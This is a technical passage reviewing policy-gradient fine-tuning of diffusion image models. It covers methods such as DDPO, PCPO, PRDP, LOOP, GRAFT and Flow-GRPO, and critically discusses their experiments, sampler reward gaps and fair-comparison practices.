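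When PCPO's parts were added to DDPO one at a time, each reduced clipping, and the equal weights sped up training the most. When DDPO was trained on only half of the denoising steps, each epoch took 58% as long and raised the reward about as much, but at the same score the images were worse and less varied.

PCPO and DDPO were compared for image quality on about 50,000 animal pictures from each model, generated once it had reached an aesthetic score of 6.90. With 512 images per epoch, PCPO had an FID of 22.06 and DDPO 24.09, where lower is better. This FID was measured against the original model's images, not real photographs, so the lower score means that PCPO changed the model less for the same gain in reward. That is useful evidence against overoptimisation, but it doesn't show that people would prefer PCPO's pictures.

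The statistical support is modest. In a test across prompts, the difference in FID had p = 0.047, but the difference on a similar measure based on a newer image-recognition network was not significant. PCPO significantly improved diversity within prompts only when combined with the larger batch. The test also accounts only for variation across prompts, so it doesn't show how much two DDPO runs with different seeds would differ.

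The other PCPO results come from later group-based methods. With DanceGRPO, a successor of DDPO based on GRPO, PCPO reached the target on the image generator FLUX.1 in 148 epochs instead of 209, and human raters preferred its images. Here PCPO reweights the loss directly, because equalising the weights through the sampler would have required drastic changes. It weights each step in proportion to how much of the path from noise to image the step covers.

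### Scoring each step

PCPO corrects the step weights that come from the noise schedule, but it still gives every step in a trajectory the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. DPOK partly addresses this with a learned value function, an estimate of $V(x_t, c)$. Used as a baseline, it removes the effect of random noise in the steps before $t$ from the advantage, but not the effect of noise in later steps.

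Two proposals from 2026 instead estimate the reward before and after each denoising step and use the change as that step's reward. Because the image is still noisy, they complete it with a deterministic sampler and score the result with the reward model. The changes add up to the final reward minus the initial estimate, so raising them all raises the final reward.

Savani and colleagues complete each intermediate image in five deterministic steps. For a 10-step image, this takes 50 extra network evaluations, plus a reward evaluation for each intermediate image. The completions are independent, so they can run in parallel. Savani and colleagues report that generation takes 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but their own timings with ImageReward, 29.8 seconds against 7.9, give a factor of 3.8. Scoring can add even more time. With intermediate images included, one large vision-language model took 115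 seconds per iteration to score the images, compared with 49 seconds for finished images alone.

They normalise the increments across all steps together, so that early steps, where the reward changes most, keep larger advantages. Normalising each step separately slowed training but led to similar final rewards.

Savani and colleagues compared their method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its iterations were slower, but it learned faster in elapsed time and ended visibly higher in three of four settings. After training on PickScore with classifier-free guidance, it scored 0.71 on GenEval's object test, against 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Without guidance, both scored 0.60. A longer run trained directly on GenEval reached 0.87, which they compare with a published 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise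 and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.97 from its own run of Flow-GRPO on the same base model.

Tong and colleagues complete every intermediate image by running all of its remaining denoising steps. For a 10-step image, counting from the starting noise, this takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 extra network evaluations, about the same as in the other method. They also give special credit to turning points, the steps where the reward stops moving against the overall trend and starts to follow it. If the reward estimates along a trajectory are 5, 4, 4.2 and 6, the step from 4 to 4.2 is a turning point. It raises the estimate by only 0.2, but it is credited with the whole change from 4 to the finished image's 6, which is 2.

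The extra credit for turning points rewards steps that make later improvements possible, but a perfect estimate of $V$ would already include those improvements. Adding them again brings back some of the randomness of later steps, which the increments were meant to remove.

In their experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the two versions of the method scored 24.67 and 24.73 on PickScore, and Flow-GRPO scored 24.02. The GenEval scores were almost equal, at 0.971 and 0.973 for the two versions and 0.967 for Flow-GRPO. The method also did better on the PickScore task with equal training time, so the extra sampling was worth the time it took on that task.

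Both methods use one deterministic completion to represent all the random ones. Tong and colleagues justify this by saying that deterministic and random samplers produce the same overall distribution of images, but that doesn't make a single completion the average of the possible outcomes from a particular $x_t$. If a half-finished picture could still become a good or a bad image of a cat, the deterministic sampler produces only one of them.

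TempFlow-GRPO (2025) instead makes a single step random and all the others deterministic. It branches the trajectory at that step and compares the finished images, so any difference in reward must come from that step. According to Savani and colleagues, the number of network evaluations grows with the number of branches and with the square of the number of steps.

TempFlow-GRPO also gives noisier steps more weight. But when Lee and Ye put extra weight on the noisiest steps in DanceGRPO, training ended up worse than with the original weights. DanceGRPO's original weights already favoured the noisy steps, while TempFlow-GRPO builds on Flow-GRPO, whose weights are distributed differently. Adding weight to the early, noisy steps therefore does not reliably help.

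The work described here includes no published tests of these step-scoring methods with DDPO. They should carry over in principle, since DDPO also has a terminal reward, but they would need a lot of computation with 50-step trajectories. Completing every intermediate image would take 1,275 extra network evaluations per generated image, and guidance would double that number.

### Random training, deterministic use

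The policy gradient needs random denoising steps, but many people generate images with a sampler that adds little or no noise. The setting $\eta$ (eta) controls the amount of noise. At $\eta = 0$ the sampler is deterministic given its starting noise, and at $\eta = 1$ it adds the standard amount.

For a perfectly trained diffusion model and very small steps, $\eta$ does not affect the distribution of images. A sampler that adds more noise also removes more, and the two effects cancel because the network's noise prediction matches the distribution of noisy images at every noise level. Fine-tuning on a reward can break this match, because DDPO changes the predictions in whatever way raises the reward of the random sampler's images. The deterministic sampler uses the same network without the sampling noise used during fine-tuning, so its images may have a different average reward. Sheng and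 colleagues call this difference the reward gap.

Training with very little noise would bring the two samplers closer but would make the gradient harder to use. With a tenth of the standard noise, the weight of the step from level 500 to 480 rises from 0.49 to 2.6. Images generated from the same starting noise also differ less, so comparing them is less informative.

Sheng and colleagues instead tried $\eta$ above 1. The ordinary formula, which multiplies the standard noise by $\eta$, can fail at these values. At $\eta = 1.5$, the step from level 40 to 20 would add noise with a variance of 0.0092 to an image that should contain only 0.0058. They used gDDIM, a generalised version of the sampler that keeps the added noise within this limit.

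They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO itself for 200 training steps and scored the images from both samplers on the training reward:

| Training reward | $\eta$ | Deterministic sampler | Random sampler | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| ImageReward | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| ImageReward | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 1.0 | 21.11 | 21.28 | 0.17 |
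| PickScore | 1.2 | 21.17 | 21.33 | 0.16 |
| PickScore | 1.5 | 21.10 | 21.36 | 0.26 |

The original model scored 0.32 on ImageReward and 20.69 on PickScore with the deterministic sampler, so most of the improvement remained after the change of sampler. Training at $\eta = 1.2$ gave the highest deterministic scores on both rewards, though only by 0.06 on PickScore. The gap between the two samplers was widest at $\eta = 1.5$. All the scores were measured after a short, fixed amount of training, so the model may have learned faster at 1.2, and the table doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary.

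In a longer run, Sheng and colleagues trained on PickScore at $\eta = 1.2$ until the model collapsed at step 1,476. The table shows the random sampler's score minus the deterministic sampler's.

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 600 | Step 1,200 | Step 1,400 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.160 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.564 |
| HPSv2 | 0.0047 | 0.0018 | −0.0028 | 0.0011 | 0.0308 |
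| Aesthetic score | 0.162 | 0.077 | 0.030 | −0.010 | 0.685 |
| PickScore (training reward) | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.907 |

The gap almost disappeared on the three rewards that weren't used for training. On PickScore, which DDPO was maximising, the gap fluctuated, reaching 0.178 at step 800, and was only slightly smaller at step 1,400 than at the start. Sheng and colleagues' claim that reward gaps consistently narrow over training is therefore too strong for PickScore.

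The gap also existed before any training, so fine-tuning can't be its only cause. Other possible causes are the finite size of the sampler's 50 steps, errors in the network's predictions, and guidance, which changes those predictions further. The gap was smaller for 300 detailed prompts than for animal names, but this was already true before training.

At the collapse, the deterministic sampler scored far worse than the random one on every measure. A DDPO run that tracks only the rewards of its own random samples could therefore underestimate the damage to the images users will see. It is safer to score checkpoints with the sampler, guidance weight and number of steps that users will have, and to treat a sudden increase in the gap between the two samplers as a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

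Results from group-based methods differ somewhat. Sheng and colleagues also trained FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which uses random steps in only part of each trajectory. With $\eta = 1.2$, the deterministic sampler consistently scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed one, the opposite of the usual result with DDPO. Tong and colleagues varied a similar noise setting on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the default is 0.7. Training was less steady at 0.4 and clearly worse at 1.0. The noise level therefore has to be tuned for each model and sampler rather than copied from DDPO's value of 1.2.

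## Training on large prompt sets and comparing with DDPO fairly

Most DDPO results so far come from training on a few dozen or a few hundred short prompts. Improving a general-purpose image model requires training on the far wider range of pictures users ask for, and DDPO has a poor record there. In two studies by researchers at Google, DDPO left Stable Diffusion no better or clearly worse, though the settings of those runs probably explain more of the failure than the policy gradient does.

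### From 45 prompts to 100,000

Deng trained DDPO and a new method, proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP). Both methods updated the full denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4, used 50 random denoising steps with a guidance weight of 5, and made 512 reward queries per epoch. A small run used 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a deer" and lasted 100 epochs. A large run used more than 100,000 prompts from the training set of the Human Preference Dataset v2 and lasted 1,000 epochs. Deng trained one model on the HPSv2 reward and another on the PickScore reward with each method.

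| Reward and test prompts | Original model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, small run, training prompts | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
| HPSv2, large run, training prompts | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |
| HPSv2, large run, new painting prompts | 0.2654 | 0.2570 | 0.3172 |
| HPSv2, large run, new photo prompts | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 |
| PickScore, small run, training prompts | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
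| PickScore, large run, training prompts | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |
| PickScore, large run, new painting prompts | 0.2059 | 0.2124 | 0.2448 |
| PickScore, large run, new photo prompts | 0.2172 | 0.1780 | 0.2387 |

On the 45 prompts, DDPO achieved 88% of PRDP's gain in HPSv2 and 93% of its gain in PickScore. On the large set, it scored below the original model on the training prompts with both rewards. Many of its images were unrelated to the prompt, and some were pure noise.

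The failure depended on the type of prompt, though. The DDPO model trained on PickScore beat the original model on new prompts for paintings and concept art, but its photographs became much worse. It may have drifted towards one style that suits only some prompts.

### Five visits per prompt

Deng suspects that DDPO failed because it lost its per-prompt normalisation. In each epoch, DDPO drew 512 prompts at random and generated one image for each. Over 1,000 epochs, each prompt therefore came up about

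$$\frac{512 \times 1000}{100{,}000} \approx 5$$

times, which is too few for a reliable average. If a program waits for 16 rewards before it uses a prompt's own statistics, only about nine of the 100,000 prompts would reach that number by the end of the run. The visits would also lie about 200 epochs apart, so most of the stored rewards would come from much older versions of the model. DDPO then has to subtract the average of the whole batch, and the advantages mostly reflect how easy each prompt is.

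To test this explanation, Deng switched off per-prompt normalisation in the small run. Training became unstable even with 45 prompts. This is good evidence that the missing normalisation can cause the failure, but the large run also lasted ten times as long and covered much more varied prompts, and these differences may also have contributed.

A second ablation removed clipping:

| Method | Clipping | 45 prompts | Over 100,000 prompts |
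|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | no | unstable | unstable |
| DDPO | yes | stable | unstable |
| PRDP | no | unstable | unstable |
| PRDP | yes | stable | stable |

Both methods needed clipping even on the short prompt list, so a weak DDPO result from a run with ineffective clipping is little evidence about DDPO itself.

### Predicting reward differences

PRDP starts from the same goal as DPOK, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trajectories of the new and the original model. The best trajectory distribution for this goal is

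$$p^*(x_{0:T} \mid c) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\exp\big(r(x_0, c)/\beta\big)}{Z(c)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the original model and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p^*(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \frac{r(x_0, c)}{\beta} - \log Z(c).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, but it is the same for every image of a prompt. PRDP therefore generates at least two images, $a$ and $b$, for the same prompt and subtracts one equation from the other. With $\ell$ for the log-ratio on the left, the best model satisfies

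$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}.$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. If the rewards are 7 and 5 and $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratio of the better trajectory should exceed that of the worse one by 4. With eight images for a prompt, the loss covers all 28 pairs.

(The formula ignores the initial-value-function bias, which is probably small with this sampler, as in DPOK.)

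PRDP also uses PPO-style clipping. It limits how far each step's log-ratio can move from its value under the model that generated the images, and uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped losses.

PRDP benefits from training on fresh images, as reward-weighted regression does. Deng trained one version on 51,200 images that the original model had generated in advance and another on new images in every epoch, with equal numbers of queries and updates. The second version matched the first's final score after about 10 of its 100 epochs.

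### PRDP's hidden policy gradient

Deng presents this regression as a way to avoid policy gradients. Yet the first update on each new batch *is* a policy gradient, as a short calculation shows. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of trajectory $i$'s log-probability, and let $u_i = r_i - \beta\ell_i$ be its reward minus the KL penalty. One step of gradient descent on all pairs among $B$ images of a prompt moves the parameters in the direction

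$$\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_{i<j}(u_i - u_j)(g_i - g_j) \;=\; \frac{2B}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(u_i - \bar u)\,g_i.$$

The right-hand side is the DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$ estimate with a KL penalty in the reward and the average over the prompt's own images as the baseline.

The two trajectories from the earlier two-step sampler, with rewards of 7 and 5 and gradients of 0.88 and −0.68, confirm this. At the start of training, $\ell$ is zero, so the pairwise formula gives (7 − 5) × (0.88 + 0.68) = 3.12. Subtracting the mean reward of 6 from each reward instead gives 1 × 0.88 + (−1) × (−0.68) = 1.56, and multiplying by $B = 2$ gives 3.12 again.

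Later updates on the same batch can differ from a policy gradient. But the published settings for the large run list only one update per batch. If the run used those settings, PRDP followed a policy gradient throughout. The KL penalty probably did little to stabilise it either. The large run used $\beta = 0.000003$, and the published code averages the log-ratio over the denoising steps. At that weight, the penalty cancels an HPSv2 gain of 0.05 only when the log-ratio averages about 17,000 per step. To reach that average, the mean of every step would have to move further than the typical length of the noise vector that the sampler adds.

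With a single update per batch, clipping can only affect rounding errors. Yet PRDP's large run was reportedly unstable without it, so the run may not have followed the listed settings exactly.

The large-scale comparison can't show that policy gradients fail on long prompt lists, because PRDP and DDPO divided their queries differently. PRDP generated eight images for each of 64 prompts and compared images from the same prompt. DDPO used the same total of 512 queries on 512 different prompts, so it usually had no other image from the same prompt for comparison. A direct test, which Deng does not report, would give DDPO the same 64 prompts with eight images each and normalise the rewards within each group.

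### Several images per prompt

Generating a group of images for each prompt removes the need for a reward history. The baseline uses only the current model's images, so it doesn't lag behind the model, and it works even if a prompt appears only once. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO normalise rewards this way.

Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, added such groups to DDPO and called the result LOOP (leave-one-out PPO). For image $i$ in a group of $k$, LOOP subtracts the average reward of the *other* images:

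$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

With rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 5, the first image gets an advantage of 8 − 5.33 = 2.67. LOOP doesn't divide by a standard deviation, and it keeps DDPO's importance ratios and clipping.

Leaving out the image's own reward makes the baseline independent of that image, so the gradient estimate is unbiased until the program reuses images. The ordinary group mean introduces a bias, as Gupta and colleagues point out. This bias is harmless because it only multiplies every advantage by $(k-1)/k$, which doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient. The first image above, for example, would get an advantage of 2 instead of 2.67.

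A group baseline also costs something, because it is itself a noisy estimate. For $k = 2$, the gradient estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 - r_2)(g_1 - g_2).$$

Each reward is the prompt's true average plus a deviation. With two images, the average cancels, and multiplying out leaves four products of a deviation and a gradient. When one image contains little signal compared with its noise, as is normal in DDPO, each product has about the variance $V$ of an estimate from one image with a perfectly known baseline. The products are nearly uncorrelated, so the variance of the two-image estimate is about $4V/4 = V$, and two images are only about as informative as one with a perfect baseline. The same calculation for a group of $k$ images gives $V/(k-1)$, so the group is equivalent to about $k - 1$ images with a perfect baseline.

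Averaging $k$ independent estimates divides the variance by $k$, and LOOP's shared baseline lowers that divisor to roughly $k - 1$. Gupta and colleagues instead state in a proof that LOOP divides the variance by $k^2$.

For the same total number of images, groups of $k$ images per prompt give a less noisy gradient than a batch average if $\tau^2 / \sigma^2$ exceeds $1/(k-1)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of average rewards between prompts and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of rewards for the same prompt. With eight images per prompt, the variance between prompts needs to exceed only a seventh of the variance within a prompt. A mixed list of user requests probably meets that condition easily. However, with groups, each batch covers fewer prompts.

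The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2, with most prompts taken from T2I-CompBench, a test of whether a model gives the right colours, shapes and textures to the right objects. One prompt is for a black ball with a white cat. The training reward was the benchmark's score, and the table shows scores on held-out prompts, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Original model | DDPO | LOOP, $k=2$ | LOOP, $k=3$ | LOOP, $k=4$ |
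|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.507 | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.752 | 0.786 |
| Shape | 0.422 | 0.566 | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.668 |
| Texture | 0.492 | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Spatial relations | 0.134 | 0.196 | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| Number of objects | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.542 |
| Aesthetic score | – | 6.68 | 6.73 | 7.12 | 7.71 |

LOOP with four images per prompt ($k = 4$) beat DDPO on every task, and for colour, shape, texture and aesthetic quality the gap was several times the variation between runs. However, the comparison matched only the number of prompts. LOOP generated and scored four times as many images as DDPO, and its training took longer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that prompts are often the scarce resource. But prompts are usually easy to obtain, while generating and scoring images takes computation or money.

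They found it surprising that $k = 2$ did no better than DDPO. The variance calculation predicts this result if DDPO's running averages were accurate, because two images with a group baseline give the same variance as one with a known baseline. The result also means that LOOP with $k = 2$ needed twice as many queries to match DDPO. DDPO may therefore be more query-efficient on prompt lists short enough for running averages to work.

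In a smaller experiment on aesthetic quality, training with the leave-one-out baseline reached higher rewards than training with a running mean, and the gap grew in later epochs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the running mean lags behind the changing model. The experiment covered one task, and it used an unofficial copy of the base model because the original was no longer available.

### Policy gradients on 1.5 million prompts

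*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, January 2024) provides the strongest evidence against a general failure at scale. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the reward. They used DDPO's clipped policy gradient and its clip range of 0.0001, but made several changes.

Keeping running statistics for each prompt was not feasible with the large prompt set, so rewards were normalised over each batch. Each iteration generated 2,048 images and then made five updates, each training one randomly chosen denoising step across all the images. Training also included the ordinary denoising loss on 12 million captioned images from the LAION collection, which moves the model's outputs back towards pictures that people made.

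The reward rose steadily and levelled off after about 1,000 iterations, or roughly two million queries. That is 1.4 images per prompt, fewer than the five in the PRDP study. So neither visiting each prompt rarely nor batch normalisation is enough on its own to make policy-gradient training fail.

This second point depends on whether the images normalised together shared a prompt, which the paper doesn't specify. In a separate task, each prompt had 16 images, and the main experiment also placed 16 images on each of its 128 GPUs. If those 16 shared a prompt and each GPU normalised its own images, the method was group normalisation. However, the paper contrasts batch statistics with DDPO's per-prompt statistics, which suggests that the batches mixed prompts.

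The comparison with other methods also shows why the training reward is a poor measure of success. Human raters compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters per pair.

| Method | ImageReward on user prompts | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | – |
| Policy gradient with denoising loss | 0.845 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training on the original model's images | 0.438 | 2 |
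| DRaFT | 0.818 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 4 |
| RAFT, repeated training on the best new images | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but ranked fourth with human raters, because its images had too much detail and high-frequency noise. Raters preferred the policy-gradient model to the original model 80.3% of the time. DRaFT was at a disadvantage because it used LoRA and only three images per GPU, compared with 16 for the policy gradient, and had no denoising loss to regularize it. The study had no DDPO baseline, so it doesn't show whether plain DDPO would have failed on the same prompts.

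The ablation clearly shows that the denoising loss limited reward overoptimisation. Without it, the images had grainy artefacts and looked less realistic after the same number of iterations. Deng credits the loss for the stability of training, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that training diverged without it. Other settings may have kept training stable, such as the learning rate of 0.000002, a fifth of the one in the original DDPO experiments.

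The same approach worked on object composition. The training set had over a million prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado", and the reward was an object detector's average confidence that each object was present. For objects the model hadn't seen in training, the score rose from 0.102 to 0.231.

### Google DeepMind's reruns

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Google DeepMind, reran DDPO on prompt lists of intermediate length in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. One run used 1,600 prompts from GenAI-Bench, and another used 5,600 from T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark above. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with VQAScore as the reward. VQAScore is a neural network's estimate of how well an image matches its prompt, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

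Their own method, GRAFT, generates images from the original model, keeps the best few for each prompt, and continues ordinary denoising training on them. This is close to one round of the threshold version of reward-weighted regression, which had performed clearly worse than DDPO in 2023. The variant P-GRAFT fine-tunes only the earlier, noisier steps and uses the original model to finish the image.

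| Training prompts | Test prompts | Original model | DDPO | GRAFT | Best P-GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | the same 1,600 | 66.87 | 65.70 | 70.51 | 71.94 |
| 1,600 | GenEval | 73.49 | 72.13 | 79.85 | 80.96 |
| 5,600 | held-out T2I-CompBench++ | 69.20 | 69.05 | 75.88 | 76.15 |
| 5,600 | GenEval | 73.49 | 69.60 | 79.57 | 80.29 |

More reward queries don't explain GRAFT's lead over DDPO. In the 1,600-prompt run, the version of GRAFT in the table scored 160,000 images and DDPO scored 16,000. But another version of GRAFT, which kept the best of four images per prompt, scored 6,400 and still gained about three points. With 5,600 prompts, GRAFT used 22,400 queries and DDPO used 25,600.

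The DDPO runs had other disadvantages. They used LoRA and kept the learning rate of 0.0003 that Black and colleagues had chosen for LoRA training, but each update averaged the gradients of 8 images instead of 64. Averaging fewer images makes each update noisier, and because AdamW rescales gradients, the updates don't get smaller to compensate. Anil and colleagues also list per-prompt normalisation as an addition, so the basic version seems to have lacked it, even though it is part of the original method.

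They then tried several variants on the 1,600 prompts. With clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.2 and advantages normalised over the batch, the reward rose briefly and collapsed after about 150 steps. They attribute the collapse partly to many importance ratios reaching the clipping limit. That explanation holds only if their code summed log-probabilities over the latent, because clip ranges this wide have no effect when the log-probabilities are averaged.

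Adding a KL penalty prevented the collapse but left little improvement. Keeping the penalty and adding a moving average of each prompt's rewards gave the smoothest training of the three, again with modest gains. This fits Deng's view that per-prompt baselines matter for stability, but it also shows that a stable run can learn very little. They don't report these two variants on the 5,600 prompts.

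The most revealing result is that PRDP also failed to improve noticeably on the original model when Anil and colleagues tried it, though they followed the published loss and settings closely. They suspect LoRA, because Deng had trained the full network. Gupta and colleagues also found LoRA unsatisfactory for DDPO and LOOP and switched to full training. But Lee and Ye got good results from DDPO with LoRA on the 45 animals, using at least 256 images per epoch where these reruns used 32. Whatever the cause, because PRDP also failed in this set-up, DDPO's failure there doesn't show a weakness specific to DDPO.

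The runs differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but comparing them rules out some simple explanations. An image-step is one denoising step of one image, which is the unit the policy gradient operates on.

| | Black and colleagues | Anil and colleagues, short list | Anil and colleagues, long list | Deng | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 398 | 1,600 | 5,600 | over 100,000 | 1.5 million |
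| Reward queries | 50,000 | 16,000 | 25,600 | 512,000 | about 2 million |
| Queries per prompt | 126 | 10 | 4.6 | about 5 | 1.4 |
| Image-steps per iteration | 12,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 25,600 if all steps were trained | 10,240 |
| Result | improved | worse than original | no gain or worse | worse than original | improved |

The run with the fewest queries per prompt succeeded, so the number of queries per prompt doesn't distinguish the successful runs from the failed ones. Small batches may explain the failures on 1,600 and 5,600 prompts but not the failure on 100,000. The remaining possible causes of that failure include the learning rate, the number of updates per batch and the missing denoising loss. Deng lists the learning rate and number of updates for PRDP but not for DDPO.

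### A baseline with half the steps missing

DDPO also serves as a baseline for few-step generators. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$ baseline for a model with four denoising steps, at noise levels 999, 749, 499 and 249. Limited GPU memory restricts training to the last two steps.

DDPO can avoid this sacrifice by backpropagating through one step at a time. A limit of two suggests that the program computes the log-probabilities of all the steps first, then backpropagates through them together.

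The missing steps can matter a great deal, since the early ones largely determine the image's layout, and extra images can't make up for them. If memory or time is short, it is better to choose the steps at random for each update, as Zhang and colleagues did. Every step can then contribute to training, so the omissions add noise instead of a permanent bias.

Using DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$ weakens the baseline further. On T2I-CompBench's colour task, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.635 for a score-function version with a per-prompt baseline and 0.682 for the version with importance ratios and clipping. A method that outperforms two steps of DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$ therefore may not outperform DDPO with importance ratios and clipping.

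### A checklist for comparisons

Each item below can change which method wins.

| Item | What a fair comparison does |
|---|---|
| Reward queries | Plots scores against all scored images, including those that a method later discards, and adds computing time if the reward is cheap |
| Images per prompt | Gives every method the same number, or tests DDPO both with one image per prompt and with groups |
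| Normalisation | States whether the statistics come from a prompt's history, its group or the whole batch, and how many prompts had enough rewards for their own |
| Clipping | Gives the range, whether the program sums or averages log-probabilities over the latent, and how often clipping occurs |
| Sampler | Uses the same number of steps, noise level and guidance weight for every method, and tests with the sampler that users will have |
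| Denoising steps trained | Covers all of them, or a random selection |
| Trained weights | Uses full training for every method or LoRA for every method, with a learning rate tuned for each |
| Restraints | Gives every method a KL penalty or denoising loss, or compares models at the same distance from the original |
| Tuning effort | Allows each method the same number of trial runs, and repeats the final ones with different seeds |

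Tuning effort is the hardest item for outsiders to judge, because researchers usually know their own method best and have the most reason to improve it. A simple safeguard is to reproduce a known DDPO result first. With the corrected aesthetic reward, Stable Diffusion 1.4 should reach a score of about 7.4 on the 45 animals after 50,000 queries. If an implementation scores well below that, its failure on 5,600 prompts may only reflect a bug or a bad learning rate. Otherwise, the next run should keep the same settings and change only the prompt list.

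## Policy gradients for flow-matching image models

DDPO works only with samplers that add noise, such as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use flow matching, and their usual samplers add no noise after the start. Since 2025, some researchers have added noise to these samplers and kept most of DDPO's policy gradient. Others train on finished images without using step probabilities.

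### A sampler without step probabilities

Flow matching connects an image $x_0$ and a sample of standard normal noise $\epsilon$ by a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

Here $t$ is a time between 0 (the image) and 1 (pure noise), not a step number. As $t$ grows, the mixture moves at the constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. The network $v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ learns to predict this velocity by minimising squared error. Many pairs of image and noise lead to the same $x_t$, so the network learns their average velocity.

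To generate an image, the sampler starts at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards in short steps of length $\Delta$:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

This formula is deterministic, so the step has no probability density, and DDPO can't compute the log-probability it needs to differentiate or the importance ratio it needs to clip.

The *finished* image does have a density, but computing it requires estimating how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby points at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give this as one reason to change the sampler. Their more important reason is that a sampler explores too few alternatives when its only randomness is the starting noise.

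### Adding noise without changing the distribution

The solution is a random sampler whose noisy images have the same distribution at every time $t$ as the deterministic sampler's. These are called the marginal distributions. Run backwards from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$, the random sampler follows the stochastic differential equation

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t)\Big]\,dt + \sigma_t\, dw.$$

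Here $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy images at time $t$, and $\nabla_x \log p_t$ is its score. The experimenter chooses the noise level $\sigma_t$, and $dw$ is a small Gaussian noise term whose variance equals the length of the time interval. At $\sigma_t = 0$, the equation reduces to the deterministic sampler. For larger values, the noise spreads the images out and the score term pulls them back by the same amount.

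The score needs no extra network. The predicted velocity already implies a prediction of the noise in $x_t$:

$$\hat\epsilon_\theta = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c), \qquad \nabla_x \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\hat\epsilon_\theta}{t}.$$

Substituting this and taking a step of length $\Delta$ gives a Gaussian policy:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta,\; \sigma_t^2 \Delta\, I\big), \qquad \mu_\theta = x_t - \Delta\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta\Big].$$

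(Liu and colleagues write $\Delta t$ both in the mean and under the square root of the noise term. It has to be negative in the mean and positive under the root. The version above has the explicit signs of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*.)

Each random step removes slightly more of the predicted noise than a deterministic step would, then adds fresh noise. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$, so $\sigma_t = 0.7$ at $t = 0.5$. A deterministic step of length 0.1 from that point reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the image from 0.5 to 0.4. The random step removes another 0.049 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.221. If the noise prediction is exact, the resulting standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.351^2 + 0.221^2} = 0.415$, about 4% above the intended 0.4. With a step of 0.025, the excess is below 0.2%.

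The two samplers therefore match only if the steps are small and the network is accurate. Liu and colleagues found that images from the random and deterministic samplers looked the same with 40 steps, but 10 steps of the random sampler produced shifted colours and blurred details. The formula for $\sigma_t$ is infinite at $t = 1$, so a program has to use a finite value for the first step.

### One Flow-GRPO update

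Once the steps are Gaussian, DDPO's gradient applies without further changes. Flow-GRPO combines it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers had developed for language models. For the prompt "a photo of four giraffes", one update works as follows:

1. Generate 24 images in 10 random steps each. Store every $x_t$ and the log-probability of every step.
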